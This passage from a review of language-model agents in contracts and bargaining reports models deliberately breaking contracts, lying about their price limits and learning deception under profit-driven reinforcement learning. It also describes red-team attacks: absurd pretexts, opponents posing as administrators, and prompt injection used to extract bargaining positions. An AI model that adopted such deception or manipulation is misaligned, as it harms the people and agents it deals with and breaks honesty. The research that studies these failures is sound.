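The language models broke between 16% and 90% of their contracts with a partner who was keeping them. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had all the food. It still made 83% of its payments, so a simple count of kept promises would make it look fairly reliable. In one game Claude Opus 5, as caterer, delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients and then deliberately stopped.

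In the unpredictable environments, the models broke contracts about as often when a careful player had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. The researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning behind each first breach. It classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, averaged over the three models. Among caterers, the share ranged from 89% for Claude Opus 5 to 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which mostly failed through poor planning. These labels are rough because they come from a single pass by one model, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

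Rewording the game also changed how often some models broke first. Sajja and Zimmermann took an environment set in catering and changed only the setting and the sums of money. One version was about hotel cleaning, with sums 100 times larger, and the other was about computing services for an AI start-up, with sums 1,000 times larger. Averaged over both roles and all three partners, Claude Opus 5's rate of breaking first rose from 32% in catering to 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in computing services. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58% to 63% and 70%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's hardly changed. Because the setting and the sums changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

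It may be unfair to call this behavior untrustworthy, because the researchers had told the models only to maximize their own payoff. In a one-off game without penalties, following that instruction practically means keeping the last payment. The results describe what these models do when nobody asks them to keep their word. Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the researchers added instructions. One was to avoid breaking the contract first, and another stated that the game was repeated and that a breach might lose the agent future contracts. With both together, the customers' payoffs dropped to about the level of the conditional complier, and the caterers' profits fell well below it.

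The promise of future business was false because the game was not repeated. An agent that worked this out would have no selfish reason to comply.

### When future business is enough

Sajja and Zimmermann also derive how much the future must matter before a selfish agent keeps its contracts. Let R be what a party earns from a deal that both sides keep, T what it earns by cheating, and P what it earns from each later deal once its partner has stopped cooperating. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next deal relative to the present one. Keeping every contract is worth at least as much as cheating now if

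R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose the goods in the earlier sale are worth 10 to the buyer and the price is 8. An honest buyer gains 2 and a cheat gains 10. If the seller refuses all further business after being cheated, P is 0, and the buyer pays as long as δ is at least 0.8. If the seller instead switches to cash on delivery, the buyer still gains 2 on every later purchase, so P is 2 and the formula requires a δ of 1. Cash on delivery therefore protects the seller from further losses but doesn't deter cheating, because even a very patient buyer does better by cheating once.

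A second argument doesn't depend on repeated business. If others can tell in advance whether an agent intends to keep a contract, only an agent that commits itself to keeping it will find partners. The proof assumes that being cheated is worse for the partner than having no deal. Sajja and Zimmermann point out that it therefore doesn't cover milder cheating, and their own results suggest an example. With a caterer who complied unconditionally, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 31 more than a customer who paid in full. The caterer's profit from an honest customer was about 50, so if the whole 31 came out of that profit, the caterer still made about 19 and would have done better to sign than to refuse, even if it had foreseen the missing payment.

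### A partner who breaks the contract at once

The programmed exploiter never pays when it is the customer and never cooks when it is the caterer. The best response to such a partner is to stop and do nothing too.

| Player | As customer: payoff with an exploiter | As caterer: profit with an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 127.9 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 145.8 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 143.3 | 0 |
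| Conditional complier | 143.7 | 0 |
| Complier | 54.6 | −28.4 |

The language models usually answered a breach with one of their own. As customers they did so in 89.5% to 100% of the games where they had the chance, and as caterers in every game. Claude Opus 5 was slower to respond. As a caterer it lost 19.6 on average by buying ingredients for a customer who had paid nothing, about 70% of what the complier lost with no defence.

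A customer that stops paying promptly can still lose money. Even the conditional complier, which started with $200, ended with $143.7, because it had paid before it could see that no food was coming. The exploiting caterer earned $56.3 from it, slightly more than an honest caterer's $49.0. A smaller first payment would have limited this loss more than a faster reaction.

Sajja and Zimmermann chose such a blatant exploiter to see whether the models would recognize one. It is also a poor exploiter when it plays the customer. With an unconditionally compliant caterer, it earned 265, while a customer who kept the contract earned 343, because an unpaid caterer soon runs out of money for ingredients. GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually paid until the end, earned 374 with the same caterer. The experiment therefore never paired the three models with a partner as good at exploitation as one of them.

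It also leaves out partners who build up trust before a large breach, as the patient deviator did in Diplomacy, and partners who fall slightly short each time and blame bad luck. Nobody could talk after signing, so the models never had to judge an excuse. They only had to react to immediate, total and visible breaches, which is the easiest part of guarding against exploitation.

### What the text leaves out

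Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Sajja and Zimmermann distinguish two ways this can happen. A contract may leave several courses of action open, or it may require something that turns out to be impossible and provide no fallback.

Even this small game shows why nobody writes a complete contract. Each week, each of the three ingredients can have one of two prices, which makes eight combinations. Over five cooking weeks, there are 8⁵, or 32,768, possible price histories, not counting lost deliveries and spoilage. A separate term for each history would be useless because the customer can't see the prices and couldn't check which term applied. Outside a game, things also happen that neither party thought of.

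A general clause in a contract can be used in ways its authors never intended. One clause in ContractSim lets the customer deduct the price of any missing dish from the next payment. Suppose the contract price of a pizza is $9 and the customer values it at $12. In a week when all ingredients are expensive, those for one pizza are priced at $8, but only about three-quarters of the ingredients ordered arrive on average, so the real cost is about $10.70. The caterer is then about $1.70 better off not making the pizza, and the customer is $3 worse off because the deduction is less than the pizza was worth to them.

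Both parties presumably meant the clause to cover bad luck, but its wording also covers deliberate shortfalls, and the customer can't tell the two apart. ContractSim counts the caterer as compliant unless it falls short two weeks in a row, so the breach rates above would not include this kind of exploitation. The customer has relied on an unwritten convention that the caterer will use the clause only when it has bad luck.

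When the researchers advised the models to consider contingency clauses, the models added them, but the added clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

An alternative is to change the game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. In the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues added one of four mechanisms to social dilemmas in which recent models had always defected.

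- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation*: players can hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated, otherwise defect".
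- *Payment contracts*: players agree in advance on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does, and the software carries them out.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and the payment contracts and voted on which to use.

A simple payment contract can remove the incentive to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the game, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, both end up with 1.5. The defector would have had 2 by cooperating, and the cooperator would have had only 1 by defecting too, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 has the same effect.

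The researchers tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, and told each to maximize its own points. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the groups achieved. The last column gives the results for a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
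|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Payment contracts | 80% | 100% |

Theory doesn't predict these differences, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation under each of these mechanisms, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Reputation was by far the least effective mechanism, and fuller records made it even less effective. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

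The figures after selection are too optimistic for an agent that can't choose whom it deals with, because they come from populations in which models that handled a mechanism badly have become rare.

Each mechanism also has a weakness. Repetition works only while another round may follow, which is why the researchers ended their games at random. A catering contract with a known last payment lacks that uncertainty. The games' reputation records were always accurate and no player could start again under a new name, but a cheat in a real market may be able to falsify records and change names. Mediation and payment contracts need trusted software that observes every action and does what the agreement requires. That is possible in games with two to four actions per player, all known in advance, but in the catering example somebody would have to find out why the pizza was missing before the software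 could act.

### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave agents the harder problem of working out for themselves what the contract should cover. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each player starts with two green chips for the neutral start and goal squares. The rest of one player's chips are red, and the rest of the other's are blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every chip left over earns 5.

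In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's steps but can later refuse. Averaged over six models, 32% of these promises failed. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These rates include cases where a player had run out of chips and could not pay. Each model played only with copies of itself.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a binding contract before the game began. In one version, a separate language model acted as judge and turned the agreement into a list of squares and who would pay for them. The game made those payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In another version, the conversation served as the contract. The judge reread it at every turn and decided whether it covered the next step.

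The list raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The results were most striking on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. There, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the list and only 46% with the conversation, a binding agreement in ordinary language.

The list and conversation contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they had to make further deals. They agreed on 1.4 such deals per game with the list and 0.7 with the conversation. When models turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract in 94% of cases with the conversation, compared with 74% with the list. They seem to have assumed that a loosely worded agreement covered more than it did. Nobody exploited that assumption here, but a counterpart could profit from it.

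Enforced contracts can also be unfair. In a third version, players could agree to share the points for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of games had a contract that gave something to only one side. The weaker player couldn't back out later, so a player who bargains badly can lose more with enforcement than without it.

Promises outside the contract also remained as easy to break as before. The experiment used older or smaller models and, for all but one of them, a single game per board, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two kinds of contract.

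### Checking messages before they arrive

Software can also enforce rules during the negotiation itself. Companies increasingly connect their agents through Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that fixes the format in which agents exchange tasks and offers but doesn't require the offers to be sensible or honest. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a checker that inspects each message before passing it to the other agent. If a message breaks a rule, for example by moving a fixed deadline or revealing a sealed bid too early, the checker returns it to the sender. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its previous one, the checker passes it on with a warning label, since the offer may be a mistake.

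In the bargaining test, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A twice as highly as B, and the other has the opposite preference. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields only 300 of the 400 points available. Two small Llama models each played 30 games per condition. With a fixed message format but no checker, they averaged 76% and 84% of the maximum, and with the checker 78% and 83%. The results were more consistent with the checker, mainly for the weaker model, whose standard deviation fell from 15 percentage points to 8. A third task, in which three agents had to share out jobs, failed in 23 of 24 attempts, so the evidence for the method is thin.

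Their auction test shows that such a checker can miss a false valuation, because one in the correct format is still a valid message. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. The item went to the right bidder in all 30 games with each model, so checking only who won would not have revealed any false valuations. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched its true valuation every time, while the smaller model's matched in only one game.

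Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checker can't detect manipulation that stays within the message format. A seller can lie about the quality of its goods in a valid offer. The checker also stops once the parties agree, so it would have caught none of the withheld payments in ContractSim.

### Who is in a position to enforce anything

All these remedies need somebody with authority over both agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much such authority exists. Under *singular governance*, one organization controls every agent and can impose any rules. Under *federated governance*, several organizations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In *open environments*, agents meet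 over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

A single organization could install any of the mechanisms above, but it needs them less because it can change the agents themselves. The mechanisms seem most useful in a marketplace, where the agents have different owners and the operator can hold payments, keep records and exclude cheats. Incomplete contracts are still a problem there, since the operator can enforce only what the parties wrote down and what it can observe.

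Reid and colleagues argue that controls in an open environment depend increasingly on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action, which no single company can supply. A company can still decide what its own agent will sign. For example, a caterer's agent can insist on payment before each delivery, and a customer's agent can refuse to pay more than a small sum in advance. When the two meet, at least one has to give way, and whichever does so relies on the other's good faith.

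## Price bargaining between language-model agents

Two agents have to agree on a price before they have a contract to keep or break. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who can buy a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and a vendor who can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. These limits are their *reservation prices*. Both do better by trading with each other at any price in between, and they bargain over how to split the $1.00 gain. The Nash bargaining solution, which the Diplomacy agents also used, sets the price at $1.50, so each gains 50 cents.

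### What haggling takes for granted

The formal rules of bargaining cover making offers, accepting them and walking away. They leave the players free to say anything else. People who haggle still rely on a few conventions:

- A stated cost is roughly true.
- A "fair" price is close to cost.
- A concession earns a concession in return.
- An opening offer is serious, so a deal is possible not far from it.

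Hagglers expect some exaggeration, so these conventions are looser than those of Hanabi, but an agent that takes bargaining talk at face value can still lose money. Suppose a buyer would pay at most $2.60 for the rice and knows only that the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer's best guess is the midpoint, $1.65, and splitting the difference between the two limits would put the price at about $2.13. If the seller falsely claims that it can't go below $2.10 and the buyer believes it, the same method puts the price at $2.35, about 22 cents higher.

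### How honest and how trusting the models were

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had language models bargain over ten cheap goods, such as bread, soap and canned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each wrote a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never traded, both earned nothing. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a profitable deal was possible every time.

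The researchers varied what the agents knew about each other's price limits. Either both agents knew both limits, only one agent did, or each knew its own limit and only the range of the other's. Each of five models played both roles, with 80 negotiations per condition.

Another model, GPT-5.2, was given both limits and rated the conversations for honesty and credulity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant lying outright about one's limit, 1 misleading without technically lying, 2 keeping quiet about unhelpful facts, and 4 being helpful even against one's own interest. For credulity, 0 meant ignoring or questioning everything the other side said, 2 weighing its claims critically, and 4 trusting it even at one's own expense. The researchers note that words such as "lying" and "credulity" are metaphors here and don't imply real intentions.

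The table covers negotiations in which one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. The last column gives the informed side's share of the available gain, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Informed side | Its honesty | Other side's credulity | Its share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Seller | 1.09 | 2.58 | 29% |
| | Buyer | 1.02 | 2.59 | 32% |
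| Claude Opus 4.7 | Seller | 1.04 | 2.28 | 28% |
| | Buyer | 1.01 | 2.61 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | Seller | 1.20 | 2.25 | 33% |
| | Buyer | 1.16 | 2.35 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | Seller | 1.13 | 2.31 | 41% |
| | Buyer | 1.26 | 2.51 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seller | 1.25 | 2.48 | 42% |
| | Buyer | 1.23 | 2.69 | 35% |

The informed agents were usually misleading, and the uninformed ones were a little too trusting. In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller with a limit of $1.29 asked for $1.95, a markup of 51%, and called it a "fair price". That is hard to call a lie, because a price that splits the gain equally is also fair in a sense and can be well above cost. Other statements were plainly false. Claude Opus 4.7, selling a loaf of bread with a limit of $1.32, told the buyer it could not go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, so the seller got 98 cents of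 the $1.32 gain to be split between them.

On average, though, misleading the uninformed side didn't get the informed side the better price. Game theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gain, but the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of it with every model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side gradually moved towards it. An opening price isn't a factual claim, so the other side can't doubt its truth. The credulous side got the better price, so the paper can't be right when it elsewhere attributes the uneven prices to credulous agents giving way to deceptive ones.

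Each model bargained only with a copy of itself, so any money one copy gained by misleading the other was money the other lost. These results therefore don't show how much a dishonest model would earn from an honest one.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was the model's share of the available gain, with nothing added to favour lying. They trained the model as a seller facing an untrained buyer, as a buyer facing an untrained seller, and in both roles at once by self-play. They ran each setup with two variants of the training method, GRPO and CISPO.

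The table shows what changed when the trained side knew both limits and its untrained partner knew only its own. Prices and profits are shares of the available gain, so if that gain is $1.00, a price change of +0.35 means the seller gets 35 cents more.

| | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained seller: price | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Trained seller: honesty rating | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Trained seller: untrained buyer's profit | −0.51 | −0.66 |
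| Trained seller: share of negotiations ending in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Trained buyer: price | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Trained buyer: honesty rating | −0.35 | −0.36 |

The untrained buyer earned 63% of the gain when it bargained with an untrained seller. With the CISPO seller, the average price was above the buyer's own limit, so the buyer lost money on average, although it could have walked away.

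Self-play reduced the pair's combined gain. Two trained copies closed fewer deals, and their deals mostly favoured the seller. When the buyer knew both limits, for example, two CISPO copies together earned 83% of the available gain, compared with 90% before training. In one sale of salt, the trained seller wrote that it wanted a price that benefits both parties and asked for $7.00. The buyer could have bought the salt elsewhere for $6.17, but it agreed to $6.50 in the next round. An untrained pair with the same limits had used almost the same polite phrases and settled on $5.84.

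The researchers conclude that training for profit produces deception without anyone asking for it. The ratings support this for one small model that trained without step-by-step reasoning. They don't show that the deception earned the extra profit, and the salt sale suggests that much of that profit came from tougher offers.

### Losses that misplaced trust can't explain

An agent can lose money because it believes something false or because it uses correct information poorly. These problems need different remedies, since scepticism won't help an agent that accepts a bad price even when it knows all the facts. One way to tell them apart is to give the agent the correct information and see whether it still accepts bad prices.

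Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested their trained sellers on buyers who knew the seller's exact limit. The sellers raised the price by 0.37 and 0.48 of the gain, at least as much as with buyers who didn't know it. No false claim about cost could have misled these buyers, so most of their losses must come from weak bargaining. The trained buyers provide some evidence for misplaced trust. They pushed the price down by 0.45 when the seller didn't know their limit, but only by about 0.30 when it did. Misplaced trust could explain part of that difference, but so could the buyers' training, since they had practised only with sellers who didn't know their limit.

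In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with accurate information about the other side. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side gave some terms more weight than others. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both agents an accurate ranked list of the other side's priorities.

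The agents understood the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, over 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their written reasoning were correct. But when only the seller was informed, it used what it had learned to offer what the buyer wanted. This raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal.

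To see how this happened, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the agent's previous one. Let Δ be how far the new offer moves a term, d the direction (+1 or −1) in which the agent thinks the other side wants it to move, and s the direction the agent itself wants. They then calculated

concession = sum of d × Δ over the terms where this is positive

own gain = average of s × Δ over the agent's own top priorities

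A seller who agrees to faster delivery but asks for a higher price in return makes a concession and still has an own gain above zero. In practice, offers that contained a concession usually had an own gain around zero or below. The informed side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

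The first price proposed predicted the final price well, while how important price was to either side hardly mattered. The agents mostly asked for nothing in return when they made concessions, as they presumably would have if they expected concessions to be exchanged. The influence of the first price therefore probably doesn't show that they relied on the convention that opening offers are serious. Making them write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer didn't help. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

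Weak bargaining also appears in games without persuasion. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three players traded coloured chips whose values differed between players, and they could only propose, accept or decline exchanges. The older models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. The 216 human players tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Nobody had told the models anything false, so gullibility can't explain their offers.

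Newer models still make such mistakes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept prices at which it would have lost money, even though it knew its cost or value. In one example, a safeguard blocked the trade. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the available gain and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal.

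### Stories that agents fall for

Gullibility better explains a loss that appears only after the opponent changes what it says, with the same agents and goods. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, partly to test how agents respond to persuasion, fake credentials and *prompt injection*, which is text written to override an agent's instructions. Smaller models such as GPT-4o were very vulnerable to prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune, according to a later summary by Huang, Payne and colleagues in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*.

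Huang and colleagues then tried tactics that few people would think to defend against. They had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to business, and turn each into about a dozen bargaining tactics, roughly 30,000 in all. Many were absurd pretexts for a low price, such as an invented treaty or an imaginary technical limit on payments. A GPT-5 buyer used them on sellers of coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, and the researchers counted any sale below $4 a bean as a loss for the seller.

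As the seller, GPT-5 took a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5 without these tactics, neither side ever took a loss. If the true loss rate there had also been 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses would have been less than 1%, so the tactics seem to have caused GPT-5's losses. There is no such comparison for Qwen3-4B, which may have sold below cost even without the tactics. Counting only losses also misses milder harm, such as when a seller is talked down from $6.00 to $4.10 and gives up most of its profit but still makes some.

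Huang and colleagues hypothesize that safety training covers the tricks that work on people. On this account, the models recognized familiar tactics, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, and held firm. They had learned no response to the absurd ones, so they went along with the story to be helpful. This resembles the explanation for KataGo's early passes, in which the program met positions that had never affected its training.

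Most of the 30,000 tactics presumably failed, which keeps the average loss rate low. A real opponent would keep only the ones that worked. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) simulated such an opponent in *Profit is the Red Team*. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They started with ordinary negotiating instructions for GPT-5.2. In each of five rounds, they generated variants, played each against the target and kept the four that earned the most. The search used only the opponent's profit, so nobody had to define manipulation.

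In one of the games, two players divide 100 points. Each gives up 30 points to take part, so a deal leaves 40 to share. A player who refuses every offer ends with 0. The table gives averages over 20 games.

| Target | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after | Target's profit after | Target's profit with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
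| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the opponent got about half of the 40 points from every target. Afterwards, all six targets lost points on average, even though they could have refused to deal. GPT-5.2 seems to have refused more often than the others. Its profit and the opponent's add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that 7 of the 20 games ended without a deal. It lost about 20 points in each of the other 13. The pattern was similar when the targets were selling an item that cost them 40 to a buyer who valued it at 80. Five of the six sold below cost on average.

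The successful opponents used urgency and made up procedures and limits. Some pretended to be an administrator or misdescribed the game's scoring. A target that believes such claims is relying on the other side's good faith, though not on any custom of haggling. Wang, Politi and colleagues point out that a filter that searches for known attacks would not flag many of the messages.

The researchers then showed each target its worst games, had it write a short list of lessons, and added these to its instructions. The targets then made a profit again, on average, against the same opponent. In preliminary tests, the improved targets also did well against newly optimized opponents in most settings. The added lessons may make an agent turn down honest offers, but these tests didn't measure that.

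The targets did well against the ordinary version of GPT-5.2, so their losses can't come from a general inability to bargain. But the search changed the opponent's offers as well as its words, and some of the new offers were far more extreme. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of repeating exactly the same offers with and without the story. If a target accepted a bad offer only when the story came with it, the cause would be misplaced trust.

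### What a friendly manner gains and costs

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) tested a wide range of negotiating styles in a competition. About 250 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Another model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

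Warm agents reached more deals. In negotiations over the chair, an agent with no warmth would reach a deal about 55% of the time and one with maximum warmth 73%, according to the researchers' statistical model. In negotiations over several issues, the warmest agents earned about 3% fewer points per deal than the coldest but about 22% more overall, because fewer of their negotiations failed. Dominant agents earned slightly more per deal in these negotiations but had no clear advantage overall.

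These findings are correlational because people chose what instructions to write, and warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in results. They still suggest that agents can lose value by refusing deals. An agent can also be warm without believing everything it is told. The agent with the best combined results prepared its limits and strategy in advance, and its instructions included safeguards against attempts to extract them. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

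The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The poor rating didn't hurt it in one-off negotiations, but it could hurt an agent that needs the same partners again.

### A shop and a market with real goods

Real customers test agents in ways that researchers don't plan. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

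Some of Claudius's losses came from carelessness rather than trust, because it often quoted prices without checking what the goods cost. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare. A second agent acted as its boss and cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

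The improvements helped most with customers who dealt in good faith, but staff who set out to trick Claudius could still do so easily. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the new boss, and Claudius believed it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later ran the shop in their newsroom and also got free goods. According to Huang and colleagues, they used false pretexts and forged documents. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which made Claudius act like a friend who wants to be nice. This would explain why it believed false stories and gave discounts to people who merely asked.

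In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees had Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each and no human involvement once bargaining began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

The company also ran three parallel markets for comparison, without carrying out their trades. In two of these, each person's agent was randomly chosen to be either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on how often it sold or what it paid, and aggressive sellers got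 higher prices mainly because their asking prices were higher.

The participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another, so the price differences probably reflect skill more than deception. People who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06.

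## Training agents to cooperate on condition

The best-known form of conditional cooperation is *tit-for-tat*, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

### Tit-for-tat, feuds and forgiveness

Suppose that in each round two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and two players who always defect earn 10 each. When tit-for-tat meets a constant defector, it cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine, so it finishes with 9 points to the defector's 14. An unconditional cooperator would finish with 0 to the defector's 50.

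Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the early 1980s because it scored well with many different partners. It also gives partners a reason to cooperate. A partner who cheats once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), then loses 3 in the next round, when it cooperates again and tit-for-tat retaliates.

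Tit-for-tat's weakness is that it punishes accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. In the rounds below, both players follow tit-for-tat, but Alice defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
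| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this deadlock, in which the players take turns defecting and have little chance of escaping the pattern. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second mistake can restore cooperation or make things worse. If Alice also defects in round 4, both players defect from then on and get 1 point each per round. If mistakes keep happening at random, however rarely, all four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run, and the average falls to 2.25.

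*Generous tit-for-tat* ends feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If Bob and Alice each forgive one defection in four, every round of the feud has a one in four chance of being the last. But if a player forgives defections with probability g, a partner who cheats once gains 2 points and expects to lose 3(1 − g) in the next round, so the partner comes out ahead when g is above 1/3. A strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row is even easier to exploit, because a partner can defect every other round and average 4 points while the forgiving player averages 1.5.

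Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity with contrition. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back, which prevents a cycle of retaliation. Generosity worked very well with partners who had not adapted to mistakes, and contrition worked even better with partners who had. But a contrite player has to know that it made the mistake. A buyer whose bank lost a payment may believe that it paid and mistake the seller's retaliation for an unprovoked attack.

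The conditional complier in the catering experiments never forgives a breach. This was safe because its partner never went back to keeping the contract after breaking it, but with partners who make honest mistakes, the complier would lose many good deals.

### When no move is labelled "cooperate"

In most tasks, nobody labels moves as cooperative or uncooperative. A cook who walks to the other side of the kitchen may be helping or getting in the way. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) extended tit-for-tat to such tasks by using what a partner stands to gain from a move to judge whether it is cooperative.

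Their agent first learns two policies by self-play. It learns a cooperative one by training for the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish one by training for its own reward alone. During a game it starts with the cooperative policy, and after each of the partner's moves it estimates

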